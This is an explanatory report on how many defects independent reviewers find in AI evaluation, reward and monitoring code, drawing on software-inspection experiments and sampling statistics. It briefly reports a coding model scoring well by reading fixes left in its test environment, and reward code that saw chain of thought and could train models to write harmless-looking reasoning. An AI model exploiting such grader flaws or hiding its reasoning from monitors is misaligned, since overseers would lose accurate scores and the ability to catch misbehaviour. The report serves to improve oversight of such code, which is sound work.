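# How effective independent review is at catching defects in AI evaluation and monitoring code

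## Evaluation code, monitoring code and independent review

In an AI evaluation, a computer program gives an AI model a series of tasks, marks the answers and reports a score. AI companies use these scores to decide whether a new model is ready for release, and whether it has abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, that call for extra safeguards. Monitoring programs check models at work and raise an alarm when one does something it should not. Like other software, both kinds of program have faults. Often a fault doesn't stop the program, which runs to the end and gives the company a wrong answer about its model.

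In an independent review, someone who did not write the evaluation or monitoring code looks for defects, which are faults in code, data or configuration that make the result differ from what the makers intended. This report covers how many defects reviewers find and which ways of organising and paying for review raise that number.

### One task, from prompt to score

An evaluation harness is the program that runs an evaluation. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model must repair real bugs in open-source software, one for each of 500 problems. The harness puts the description of a bug and some instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model, usually over the internet to a company that hosts it. A model by itself only produces text, so another layer of software, the scaffold, opens files and runs commands according to the model's output and returns the results. This happens in a sandbox,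 a closed-off computing environment that holds a copy of the software under repair. When the model has finished, the grader runs a set of tests to decide whether the repair is right. For a multiple-choice question, the grader would search the answer for a letter, and for an open question, the grader is often a second model. The harness records each pass or fail and averages them into a score. Bugs can enter at any of these stages, according to *Why benchmarking is hard*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations.

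Training uses many of the same components as evaluation. Reward code scores the model's behaviour, and the training process adjusts the model to raise that score. A fault in reward code therefore changes the model itself, towards whatever behaviour the fault rewards, rather than just producing a wrong test result as a faulty grader would.

A monitor is a program, often another model, that reads what an AI system does or writes and flags problems. Many monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. These monitors also depend on the reward code. AI companies have reported reward code that mistakenly took the chain of thought as input, which can train a model to write reasoning that looks harmless.

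### A bug that raises the score

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a harness has 200 coding tasks and that its grader settles each one with two lines:

```
failures = test_output.count("FAILED")
passed = (failures == 0)
```

The test program prints "FAILED" for every test that fails, and the grader passes any answer that produces no such line. Some answers contain an error so basic that the test program stops before running any tests. It then prints a different message, so the grader counts zero "FAILED" lines and records a pass.

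Model A solves 120 of the 200 tasks and crashes the test program on another 30. The harness counts crashes as passes, so it reports a score of 75% when the true score is 60%. Model B solves 130 tasks and crashes the test program on 4, for a reported score of 67% and a true score of 65%. The weaker model's reported score is eight points higher, and the log shows 200 tasks completed without an error. The 34 wrong answers counted as correct are false passes. A false fail is the opposite mistake, as when a grader rejects "0.50" because its answer key has "0.5".

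A developer who tried this grader on one good answer and one ordinary bad one would see it grade both correctly. A reviewer can find the bug only by considering what the test program prints when it crashes or by reading some of the answers that passed. In reward code, the same two lines would train a model to submit programs that do not run.

The coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a developer found that the test environment contained the software's complete version history, including later changes, and that the model had read the fixes there. The score had already drawn attention for several days.

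Defects like these are hard to notice because there is usually no known correct output to compare with. Employees will soon complain if a payroll program underpays them, but nobody knows in advance what a new model should score, so 75% looks no more suspicious than 60%. Nobody has a reason to look further when the score is close to what the team hoped for. Even correct code can report a wrong score if the benchmark's tasks are flawed, and auditors have found flawed tasks in several well-known benchmarks.

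Defects in monitors are especially hard to notice. If a monitor raises no flags in 10,000 conversations, the model may have behaved well, or the monitor may have been reading empty files. Running the monitor on a conversation with known misbehaviour would distinguish these cases, but someone has to think of doing it.

### How far the setup moves a score

Even a very simple benchmark has many settings to get wrong. Epoch AI's guide compares how four software libraries run one such benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The libraries word the prompt differently, and only two of them tell the model to think step by step. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, is 0.0 in EleutherAI's library, 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and Groq's openbench, and 1.0 in OpenAI's gpt-oss code. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and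 temperatures on one model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

That spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much. With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the wording of the prompt probably matters little on this test. For the same reason, a harness bug that changed scores by four points could go unnoticed in the results for a long time.

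Scaffolds matter more. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The company that hosts the model can matter more still. Epoch AI ran the open model GLM-4.6 through a range of hosts, and on the chart that The Decoder describes, GPQA-Diamond scores ranged from around 80% with the best to below 40% with the worst. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or truncated answers. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which it does not normally do in its published scores, so the range is wider than a careful evaluator would report. In the same experiment, a setting for how hard the model should reason was lost between the service that passed on the requests and one of the hosts. This produced no error, and the model scored the same at low, medium and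 high effort.

Evaluators can also run the same benchmark differently without knowing it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its staff learned this from transcripts (full logs of what a model wrote and did) that other evaluators had posted. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify which setting was preferred.

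Published scores are still useful. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, and most agreed closely. But a reviewer can't find some defects by reading the code alone. A temperature of 1.0 is a defect only if the team intended a different value, so a reviewer needs a record of what the team intended. Reading the harness code would not have revealed the lost reasoning setting either, because it showed only in the results.

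### Kinds of review

"Review" covers several practices that require very different amounts of effort. In a formal inspection, participants have assigned roles, prepare beforehand, and record each defect they find. Most software teams now use a lighter practice, change-based code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it goes into the shared code. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey of 327 studies by Yang, Gao and colleagues, describes the usual process as one in which a developer submits a change, reviewers comment on it, the developer revises it and replies, and the developer merges it once a reviewer approves. The reviewer mostly sees the lines that changed. In the invented grader, those lines look sensible, and the problem is in another program's output.

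Here, an audit means an examination of finished code or results by people outside the team that made them. Safety engineers use the word more narrowly. In The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), an audit checks whether people followed the required procedures, while a separate "assessment" is used to judge whether the system is safe enough. A report that an AI company's evaluations have passed an audit could use the word in either sense, but only an examination of the code or its results is likely to catch a bad grader.

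In independent verification and validation (IV and V), an organisation separate from the developer checks the software, often while it is still being built. Verification checks whether the software matches its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. For a grader, verification would mean comparing the code with the written scoring rule, and validation would mean checking whether an answer that satisfies the rule really solves the task.

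### Kinds of independence

The usual definitions of independence come from IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation. The IEEE (2005) edition divides independence into three parts.

Technical independence means the reviewers did not help build the software and form their own understanding of the problem. They should also have their own test tools, or at least test the ones they share with the developer, since a fault in a shared tool can hide a fault in the software. An outside evaluator who reruns a company's harness unchanged will get scores affected by the same bugs.

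Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the budget, so the developer cannot stop an inquiry by withdrawing its funding.

Few arrangements have all three in full. IEEE lists five common forms:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
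|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate firm that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
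| Embedded | Developer's staff working alongside the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The modified form is closest to an AI company hiring an outside firm to check its evaluations, and the authorities disagree about how independent it is. IEEE counts its finances as independent because the main contractor sets aside a separate budget for the checking. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter on the checking of Space Shuttle software, describes the checkers as not fully independent because the organisation that directs the developers also directs and funds the checkers.

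Reviewers' distance from the project also has drawbacks. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further the checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. Outside reviewers may also read less. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, describes the assessments that outside firms often carry out on industrial safety systems, in which one or two people prepare for a few days, spend a day or two on site, and spot-check the main documents.

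Safety standards require more independence as the possible harm grows. DO-178C, the main standard for software in aircraft, has five levels, from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic. Developers must show that they have met a list of objectives, some of them "with independence", which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains as a check by someone who did not produce the item. The number of these objectives rises with each level, and they make up more than two fifths of the 71 objectives at level A, according to a table from Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets how independent the assessor must be. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* says that an independent person is enough at the lowest of its four levels, but the highest requires an independent organisation. NASA requires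 independent verification and validation on human spaceflight and on projects that cost over $1 billion, and its *SWE-141* bars any company associated with the developer from doing it.

These rules record what experienced engineers think prudent, but they are weaker evidence of how many more defects an independent reviewer finds. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C and often could not. The committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed on the objectives but not on the reasons for them, and agreed even less on why a given objective belonged to a given level.

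### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a review worked. Recall is the share of the defects present that the review finds, and precision is the share of the reported defects that are real. Suppose a harness contains 20 defects and a reviewer files 15 reports, of which 12 are real. Recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and precision is 12 out of 15, or 80%.

A reviewer can usually raise recall at the expense of precision, or the reverse. CAISI faced this trade-off when it used AI models to search transcripts for cheating. It started with deliberately "overzealous" reviewers because its staff could weed out false alarms by hand but could not recover cases the reviewers had missed. Neither measure reflects how serious a defect is. If code has 19 spelling mistakes in its log messages and a two-line bug in its grader, a review that finds only the spelling mistakes has a recall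 of 95%.

Precision is fairly easy to measure, since the developers can check each report. Measuring recall requires the total number of defects, including the ones nobody has found. If the harness in the example were real working software, its owners would know only about the 12 confirmed defects and could not tell whether the reviewer's recall was 100% or 20%. IEEE acknowledges in its advice on measurement that a low defect count may mean that the developers did good work, the checkers did poor work, or some of both.

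Experimenters plant defects in code, known as seeded defects, so that they know the total. For software in use, researchers can count the defects found after the review. That count leaves out defects that are still hidden, so the recall calculated from it is normally too high.

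## What a second or third reviewer should add in theory

Suppose one reviewer finds half of the defects in an evaluation harness. How much a second or third reviewer of the same code adds depends on whether they find defects the first missed or mostly find the same ones again.

In the simplest model, every reviewer has the same probability p of finding any given defect, and one reviewer's success has no bearing on another's. A single reviewer misses the defect with probability 1 − p, and k reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. So the probability that at least one of them finds it is

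1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 50%, two reviewers find 75% of the defects, three find 87.5%, and ten find 99.9%. If this model were right, a company could make up for mediocre reviewers by hiring more of them.

### Easy and hard defects

The model overestimates the benefit of adding reviewers because some defects are much harder to find than others. Most programmers would notice a misspelled file name, but far fewer would notice the crash bug in the invented grader.

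Suppose a harness has 100 defects, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding any given easy defect and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. The reviewers work separately.

| Reviewers | Easy defects found | Hard defects found | All defects found | Simple model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 59% | 75% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 27.1% | 63.5% | 87.5% |
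| 7 | 100% | 52.2% | 76.1% | 99.2% |

The second reviewer adds 9 percentage points, instead of the 25 that the simple model predicts, because the first has already found most of the easy defects. It takes seven reviewers to find more than 75% of the defects, the share that the simple model predicts two would find.

The mathematics comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the versions fail independently, as the method's supporters expected, only if every input is equally difficult. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to people looking for defects.

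Let q be the probability that a reviewer misses a particular defect. Two reviewers working separately both miss it with probability q². Averaged over all the defects, the probability that both miss is

average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

The variance measures how much q differs from one defect to another. It is zero if all defects are equally hard to find and positive otherwise, so joint misses are at least as common as the simple model predicts. In the example, q is 0.1 for easy defects and 0.9 for hard ones, so the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. The share of defects that both reviewers miss is therefore 25% + 16% = 41%.

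If the first reviewer missed a defect, there is a 90% chance that it is a hard one, so the second reviewer has an 82% chance of missing it too. The misses are correlated only because some defects are harder to find than others, so reviewers can be independent in every sense that IEEE defines and still overlook the same ones.

The effect can be large even when no input is especially hard. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no more than 10% of programmers would get any given input wrong. A designer who assumed independence would calculate that a voting system needs five versions to push its failure rate below one in a billion, when it would actually need seventeen.

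Voting can also undo the benefit of extra reviewers. A team that gets too many false alarms might keep only the defects that at least two of its three reviewers report. In the example, this team would keep 97.2% of the easy defects and 2.8% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. Its precision would probably improve, but its recall would be no better than a single reviewer's.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

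Eckhardt and Lee had little evidence on how much difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence a year later, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

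Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23, including those six, gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. One part of the task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs. The student with the most experience of this type of software had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but still made several of the same mistakes as the others.

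Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the students in the experiment had written a small program with too little testing and no prescribed development method. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They cited a UCLA study of six versions in six programming languages, where the teams removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and only one pair of those faults was identical.

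In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested its own programs for independence. They also argued that the team's 64-page specification had fixed so much of the design that the versions could hardly differ. Their strongest evidence was a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently and whose team included one of the critics.

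That replication makes it hard to defend independence as a default assumption. It doesn't establish how strong the correlation is in larger programs or among professionals, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had used. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that, in Knight and Leveson's data, voting groups of three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single programs.

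Reviewing a program is a different task from writing one, but there is some evidence that reviewers miss the same things programmers do. A tester who overlooks the same case as the programmer, such as an angle of 180 degrees, will not write a test for it. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite an experiment on eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

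### Reviewers who use different methods

So far every reviewer has found the same defects hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately work in different ways. For two reviewers, let q_A be the probability that someone using method A misses a given defect, and q_B the same for method B. The probability that both miss a defect, averaged over all of them, is

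(average of q_A) × (average of q_B) + covariance of q_A and q_B

The covariance is positive if defects that are hard to find with method A also tend to be hard to find with method B. If they tend to be easy to find with method B, the covariance is negative and the two reviewers do better than the simple model predicts.

If reviewer A instead finds 90% of one half of the defects and 10% of the other half, and reviewer B does the reverse, each still finds 50% alone. But every defect is easy for one of them, so both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Together they find 91%, compared with 59% for two reviewers with the same strengths.

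A reviewer who reads a few dozen of the answers that the invented grader passed has a good chance of noticing the crash bug, which a reviewer reading the code would probably miss. But the first reviewer might well overlook a fault in how the harness averages scores, which the code reader would catch.

Real methods are much less certain to complement each other this neatly. When Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from the Knight and Leveson data, it was positive. They found a negative correlation only in another experiment, which used seeded defects and which the 2001 review calls rather contrived. Even with a positive correlation, two different methods that are equally good on their own do better than one method used twice.

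Littlewood and colleagues expected more from combining ways of finding defects than from combining programs, and illustrated this with data from an experiment on railway signalling. Students looked for eight seeded defects in each of two programs. The results that counted came from 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested the running program. Some defects were hard for only one group. In the second program, 94% of the testers and 15% of the code readers missed one defect, while 28% of the testers and 81% of the code readers missed another. The researchers could use these rates to calculate what share of the defects different pairs of students would miss.

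| Pair | Program 1, if misses were independent | Program 1, given how hard each defect was | Program 2, if misses were independent | Program 2, given how hard each defect was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 17.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 22.3% | 28.2% | 24.3% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.4% | 19.9% | 21.7% | 17.9% |

The mixed pair misses the fewest defects in both programs, although testers did slightly worse than code readers on their own. In the second program, it misses fewer than it would if the two reviewers' misses were independent. With only sixteen defects and student reviewers, the exact figures don't mean much. The pairs are also hypothetical, and real colleagues who discuss the code or learned from the same teacher may miss the same defects more often than the calculation allows.

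Under the model, a manager with a fixed budget does best by spreading reviewers as evenly as possible over equally effective methods. With five reviewers and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. An even split may not be best if the methods differ in effectiveness, since a second pass with a good method may find more than a first pass with a poor one.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models can write them at little cost. Language models can produce many reviews just as easily. But running one model ten times is closer to repeating one method than to combining ten, and different models may also miss the same defects.

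### Estimating how many defects remain

When two people have reviewed the same code, the overlap between their lists offers a way to estimate how many defects neither of them found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. A biologist catches and marks n1 animals, releases them, and later catches n2 animals, of which m have marks. If marked animals are as common in the second catch as in the whole population N, then m/n2 = n1/N, and so

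N = n1 × n2 / m

Researchers began using capture-recapture on software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. One reviewer's list of defects serves as the first catch, and the other reviewer's list serves as the second.

The formula works well if all defects are equally easy to find. With 100 defects and two reviewers who each have a 50% chance of finding any given defect, they find about 50 each, with about 25 in common, so the estimate is 50 × 50 / 25 = 100.

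In the example with easy and hard defects, each reviewer again finds 50, of which 45 are easy. The two lists share about 41 defects, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The reviewers have found 59 different defects between them, so by this estimate only two are left, but the actual number is 41. A team seeing this much agreement would probably conclude that the code was nearly clean.

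The formula can also overestimate the number of defects. The two reviewers with opposite strengths find 50 defects each, with only 9 in common, which gives an estimate of about 278. They have found 91 of the 100 defects, but the estimate implies that about 187 more remain.

More elaborate estimators reduce the problem but don't remove it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared six of them on data from NASA professionals who had inspected requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors they were rather inaccurate. The researchers recommended the jackknife estimator, which allows for defects of different difficulty. Its simplest form for two reviewers is the number of defects found plus half the number that only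 one reviewer found. In the example, this gives 59 + 18/2 = 68, which is still far below 100.

Many reviews have only two reviewers. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated such reviews under 48 sets of conditions and got the best results from a version of the formula that corrects for small samples. Using it to decide whether to inspect again worked better than never inspecting again, which was the usual practice. In the example, this version also gives an estimate of about 61. So when two reviewers work in much the same way, a high estimate is a good reason to inspect again, though a low one gives little reason to stop.

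A team can also seed defects and count how many the reviewers find. If reviewers find 16 of 20 seeded defects and 40 real ones, their recall on the seeded defects is 80%, which suggests 50 real defects in total. The estimate assumes the seeded defects are as hard to find as the real ones. Briand and colleagues cite earlier researchers who thought seeded defects were usually much easier to find, in which case this estimate is too low as well.

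### Sampling audits

An auditor can also look for defects by reading records, such as transcripts of a model's answers or the exact text that a grader received. There are usually far too many to read, so the auditor takes a random sample. If a fault affects a fraction f of the records, the probability that a sample of n records contains at least one affected record is

1 − (1 − f)^n

This is the formula from the start of the section, with records in place of reviewers. The independence assumption holds here because the auditor picks each record at random.

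*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses faults that exposed a model's chain of thought to Anthropic's reward code. One affected 8% of records and another affected 0.01%. A random sample of 100 records has a more than 99.9% chance of including the first fault and about a 1% chance of including the second. Redwood thinks that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the first fault, and that the second would have been harder to spot.

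An auditor would need about 30,000 records to have a 95% chance of including the rarer fault. If a sample of 100 records is clean, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the fault affects fewer than about 3% of all records. The same arithmetic applies when safety engineers test systems that must almost never fail. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a reactor's protection system must handle about 4,600 test demands without a failure to give 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands.

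The sample also has to be spread randomly across training environments. AI companies train models in many separate environments, each with its own tasks and often its own reward code. Redwood Research describes the 8% in one place as a share of training episodes and in another as a share of environments, and the difference matters for an auditor. Suppose that 8% of environments are faulty and that an auditor reads 20 records from each of five environments. Those 100 records give the auditor only five chances to include a faulty environment, so the probability of including at least one is about 34%. Reading one record from each of 100 environments would raise the probability of finding a fault above 99.9%, if the fault shows in every record from a faulty environment.

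All of these figures are probabilities that the sample contains a faulty record, which the auditor still has to recognise. Redwood Research expected the audit of 100 records to work only if someone had told the reader that the reward code was not supposed to see the chain of thought. Without that knowledge, a reader could go through eight faulty records and find nothing wrong. If there is an even chance that the reader knows what to look for, the audit catches the fault about half the time. Reading 10,000 records instead of 100 would hardly help, but adding a second reader with a different background might.

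## Experiments that count how many known defects reviewers find

The formulas for several reviewers use the probability that one reviewer finds a given defect. Researchers measure this probability by giving people a program with known defects and counting how many each person finds. Some researchers insert the defects themselves, and others keep the original programmer's mistakes.

The experiments differ from real reviews in several ways. A session lasts a few hours, so the programs are usually only a few hundred lines long. The reviewers are students or hired programmers who have never seen the code before and lose nothing if they miss a defect. They also know the code contains defects, which a colleague approving a routine change does not. Some of these differences probably raise recall and others lower it, so the results are only a rough guide to what a reviewer would find in an evaluation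 harness.

### Reading code compared with running it

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985; journal version 1987) compared reading a program with two ways of testing it. The 74 participants were 42 students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, who averaged ten years' experience. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and had 34 defects in total. Two of the programs had 19 of these defects, all of them mistakes the programmer had really made. The other two had a mixture of original and seeded defects.

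Each person used a different method on each of three programs. The code readers had the specification and the source code but could not run the program. They worked out what each small part did, combined those findings into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification. The code had no comments, which made this harder. The functional testers had the specification and could run the program, but did not see the code. The structural testers used the code to choose inputs that would run every statement, and only then received the specification to check the output against.

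Code readers found 54% of the defects on average, functional testers about 55% and structural testers 41%. The professionals found the most defects by reading, 5.1 per program, compared with 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing, although they mostly used functional testing at work. They also found defects faster by reading, at 3.3 an hour compared with 1.8 for either kind of testing. The students did no better by reading than by functional testing. In a similar experiment by other researchers, inexperienced people found as many defects by reading as by testing, but functional testing was more efficient.

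Individual scores varied widely around the averages. The standard deviation for code readers was 29 percentage points, so scores of 25% and 83% were both fairly ordinary. Across all three methods, scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

Some of that spread came from the programs. Dividing the professionals' average finds by the number of defects in each program gives very different levels of recall:

| Program | Defects | Average number found | Share found |
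|---|---|---|---|
| List-handling routines | 7 | 5.2 | 75% |
| Text formatter | 9 | 4.2 | 47% |
| Database program | 12 | 3.4 | 28% |

The same 32 people produced all three rows, using all three methods. The database program was the longest, more than twice as long as the list-handling routines, but the programs also had different kinds of defects. Of the seven defects in the list-handling routines, three appear when a list has exactly one element and two more when a list grows beyond five, so anyone who thought to check those two cases could find most of them. Three programs are too few to tell how much of the difference is due to length. If length is the main reason, 28% is a better guide than 54% to the share of defects one person would find in an evaluation harness, which is often much longer than any of these programs.

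### Defects that readers and testers missed

The code readers found just under half of the interface defects, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it, while each group of testers found less than a third. The crash bug in the invented grader is an interface defect, because the grader assumes that the test program prints "FAILED" whenever an answer is wrong. Functional testers found two thirds of the control defects, which send the program down the wrong path, while each of the other two groups found fewer than half. These differences support the idea that a reader and a tester together will find more defects than two readers would.

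Basili and Selby also recorded the inputs that the testers tried, so they could tell whether a tester missed a defect because no input triggered it or because the tester didn't notice the wrong output. On average, the testers' inputs made 68% of the defects visible in the output, and the testers reported 70% of those.

Someone who checks an evaluation by reading a sample of transcripts or graded answers can fail in the same way. They could overlook more or less than 30%, since the testers had a written specification to compare with the output and transcript readers often don't.

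The professionals also overestimated how many defects they had found. After each session, they guessed on average that they had found 75% of the defects, when they had found 50%. Code readers' guesses were generally higher when they had found more (a correlation of 0.79), but functional testers' guesses had no significant relationship with their results. A company that asks its reviewers how thorough they were will probably get an overestimate.

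### Experience and false alarms

Experience helped only modestly. The eight most senior professionals, who had worked for 15 years on average, found 5.0 defects per program, compared with 4.2 for the middle group and 3.9 for the most junior. Across all participants, years of experience had a correlation of only 0.22 with the number of defects found, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation. Experience correlated more strongly with speed, at 0.41.

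An experiment published in 2013 had a similar result for security defects. The researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types: cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery and SQL injection. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones were not necessarily more accurate or effective.

The fact that nobody found all seven vulnerabilities is only weak evidence about average recall. If each reviewer had a 50% chance of finding each vulnerability, each would have less than a 1% chance of finding all seven, so probably none of the 30 would. If the chance were 80%, about six of the 30 would be expected to find all seven. The result is therefore evidence against very high recall, unless one of the vulnerabilities was much harder to find than the rest.

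The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklistbased and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009) gives individual results for 20 final-year students at the University of Ibadan in Nigeria, and these show the same tendency. The students read 156 lines of Java that did matrix arithmetic and contained 18 seeded defects. Each student found between 22% and 61% of the defects, and the average was 39%. The student who found the most defects, 11, also made the most false reports, six. Across all 20 students, the correlation between the numbers of true and false reports works out at about 0.4. About 71% of the students' reports were true (142 true and 59 false).

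One explanation is that equally skilled people differ in how sure they need to be before they report something, so those who report more real defects also tend to raise more false alarms. A company that prefers reviewers who rarely raise false alarms may therefore end up with people who keep their doubts to themselves. There were exceptions, such as one Ibadan student who found seven defects without making a false report.

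### Experiments on the number of reviewers

Akinola and Osofisan also reported results for teams of one to four. The students had worked alone, so the researchers formed the teams on paper afterwards, with one team of each size from the ten students who had a checklist and another from the ten who did not. Without a checklist, teams of one, two, three and four scored 28%, 47%, 50% and 46%. With a checklist, they scored 44%, 31%, 24% and 39%. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that adding a second reviewer helps a great deal without a checklist and does harm with one.

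Each team's score is the average of its members' scores, so it doesn't measure how many defects the team found together. In the two-person team without a checklist, one student found eight of the 18 defects and the other found nine. Together they could have found as few as nine, if one list contained the other, or as many as 17, if the lists had no defect in common. The published score would be 47% in both cases. With only one team of each size, the differences between teams also depend heavily on who was in which team. The individual scores are useful, but the experiment provides no evidence about how many reviewers to hire.

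In a much better experiment, *An experiment to assess the cost-benefits of code inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) studied professional developers at work at Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment. Over 18 months they observed 88 inspections of new code for a telephone switching system, and varied the size of the team and the number of inspection sessions. Because this was working software with an unknown total number of defects, they could compare how many defects the teams found but not their recall. In a second paper, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), they report that these changes made no significant difference to the rate at which teams found defects, though some combinations made inspections take much longer. An earlier comparison, without experimental controls, had also found no difference between teams of three, four and five.

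This result counts against the expectation that extra reviewers find many more defects. It fits the model in which some defects are much harder to find than others, because a second reviewer adds only a modest amount in that model. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain, because Porter and colleagues found a large amount of variation that team size and sessions did not explain. In the example with easy and hard defects, the second reviewer added nine percentage points. If inspections varied as much as the individual scores in Basili and Selby's experiment, which had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, an experimenter would need about 140 inspections for each team size to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large. The Lucent experiment had 88 inspections in total.

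So the Lucent result is good evidence against a very large benefit from bigger teams, but weak evidence against a small one. It also comes from teams in an organised inspection, so a company that gives the same code to two reviewers who have no contact with each other might get a different result.

### The Pvote review

In most of these experiments, the reviewers did not know the code and had little help. Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up nearly the opposite conditions when they asked a small group of experts to review Pvote, a program for electronic voting machines. Yee had written it in about 460 lines of Python and had tried to make it as easy to check as possible.

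In a message that appears in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), Wagner says the reviewers received an outline of the program's design principles and an assurance document, a detailed argument for why the authors believed the program was secure, fit for its purpose and free of bugs. Wagner also says the authors were there to answer questions, which helped the reviewers understand the code quickly.

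Part of the review tested whether the experts could catch a dishonest programmer. Yee and Wagner deliberately inserted defects into the finished program and gave the reviewers the altered version. They pointed the reviewers to a region of about 100 lines in a single file and told them it contained at least one bug. That region was roughly a fifth of the program, and the reviewers could consult the rest to see how it fitted together.

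Yee and Wagner warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might not always tell the truth. To save time, they promised honest answers to any question the reviewers could have settled by a mechanical check or from an independent source, such as how Python works or what the program does when it runs. For anything else, such as whether a piece of code was safe, the reviewers had to rely on their own judgement.

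Before an election, officials usually test a voting machine by casting some ballots, with at least one vote for each candidate, and checking the count. Yee and Wagner chose a bug that this kind of test would miss, so that finding it would depend on the review. A similar test would miss the crash bug in the invented grader.

Yee concluded in his dissertation that small teams and short timeframes are not enough to find defects that a hostile author has hidden. This is an expert's judgement from one review with few people and few defects, and it doesn't provide a recall figure that applies elsewhere. The conclusion is still discouraging because the conditions were so favourable. Reviewers of an evaluation harness would rarely have so little code to read or such a full explanation of it, and nobody could tell them which 100 lines to examine.

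However, most defects in evaluation code are accidents that nobody is trying to make look harmless. Yee's conclusion applies most directly where someone might want a defect to stay hidden, such as when an employee's bonus depends on a score or an AI model writes part of the code used to test it. For ordinary mistakes, the experiments by Basili and Selby and by Akinola and Osofisan are a better guide.

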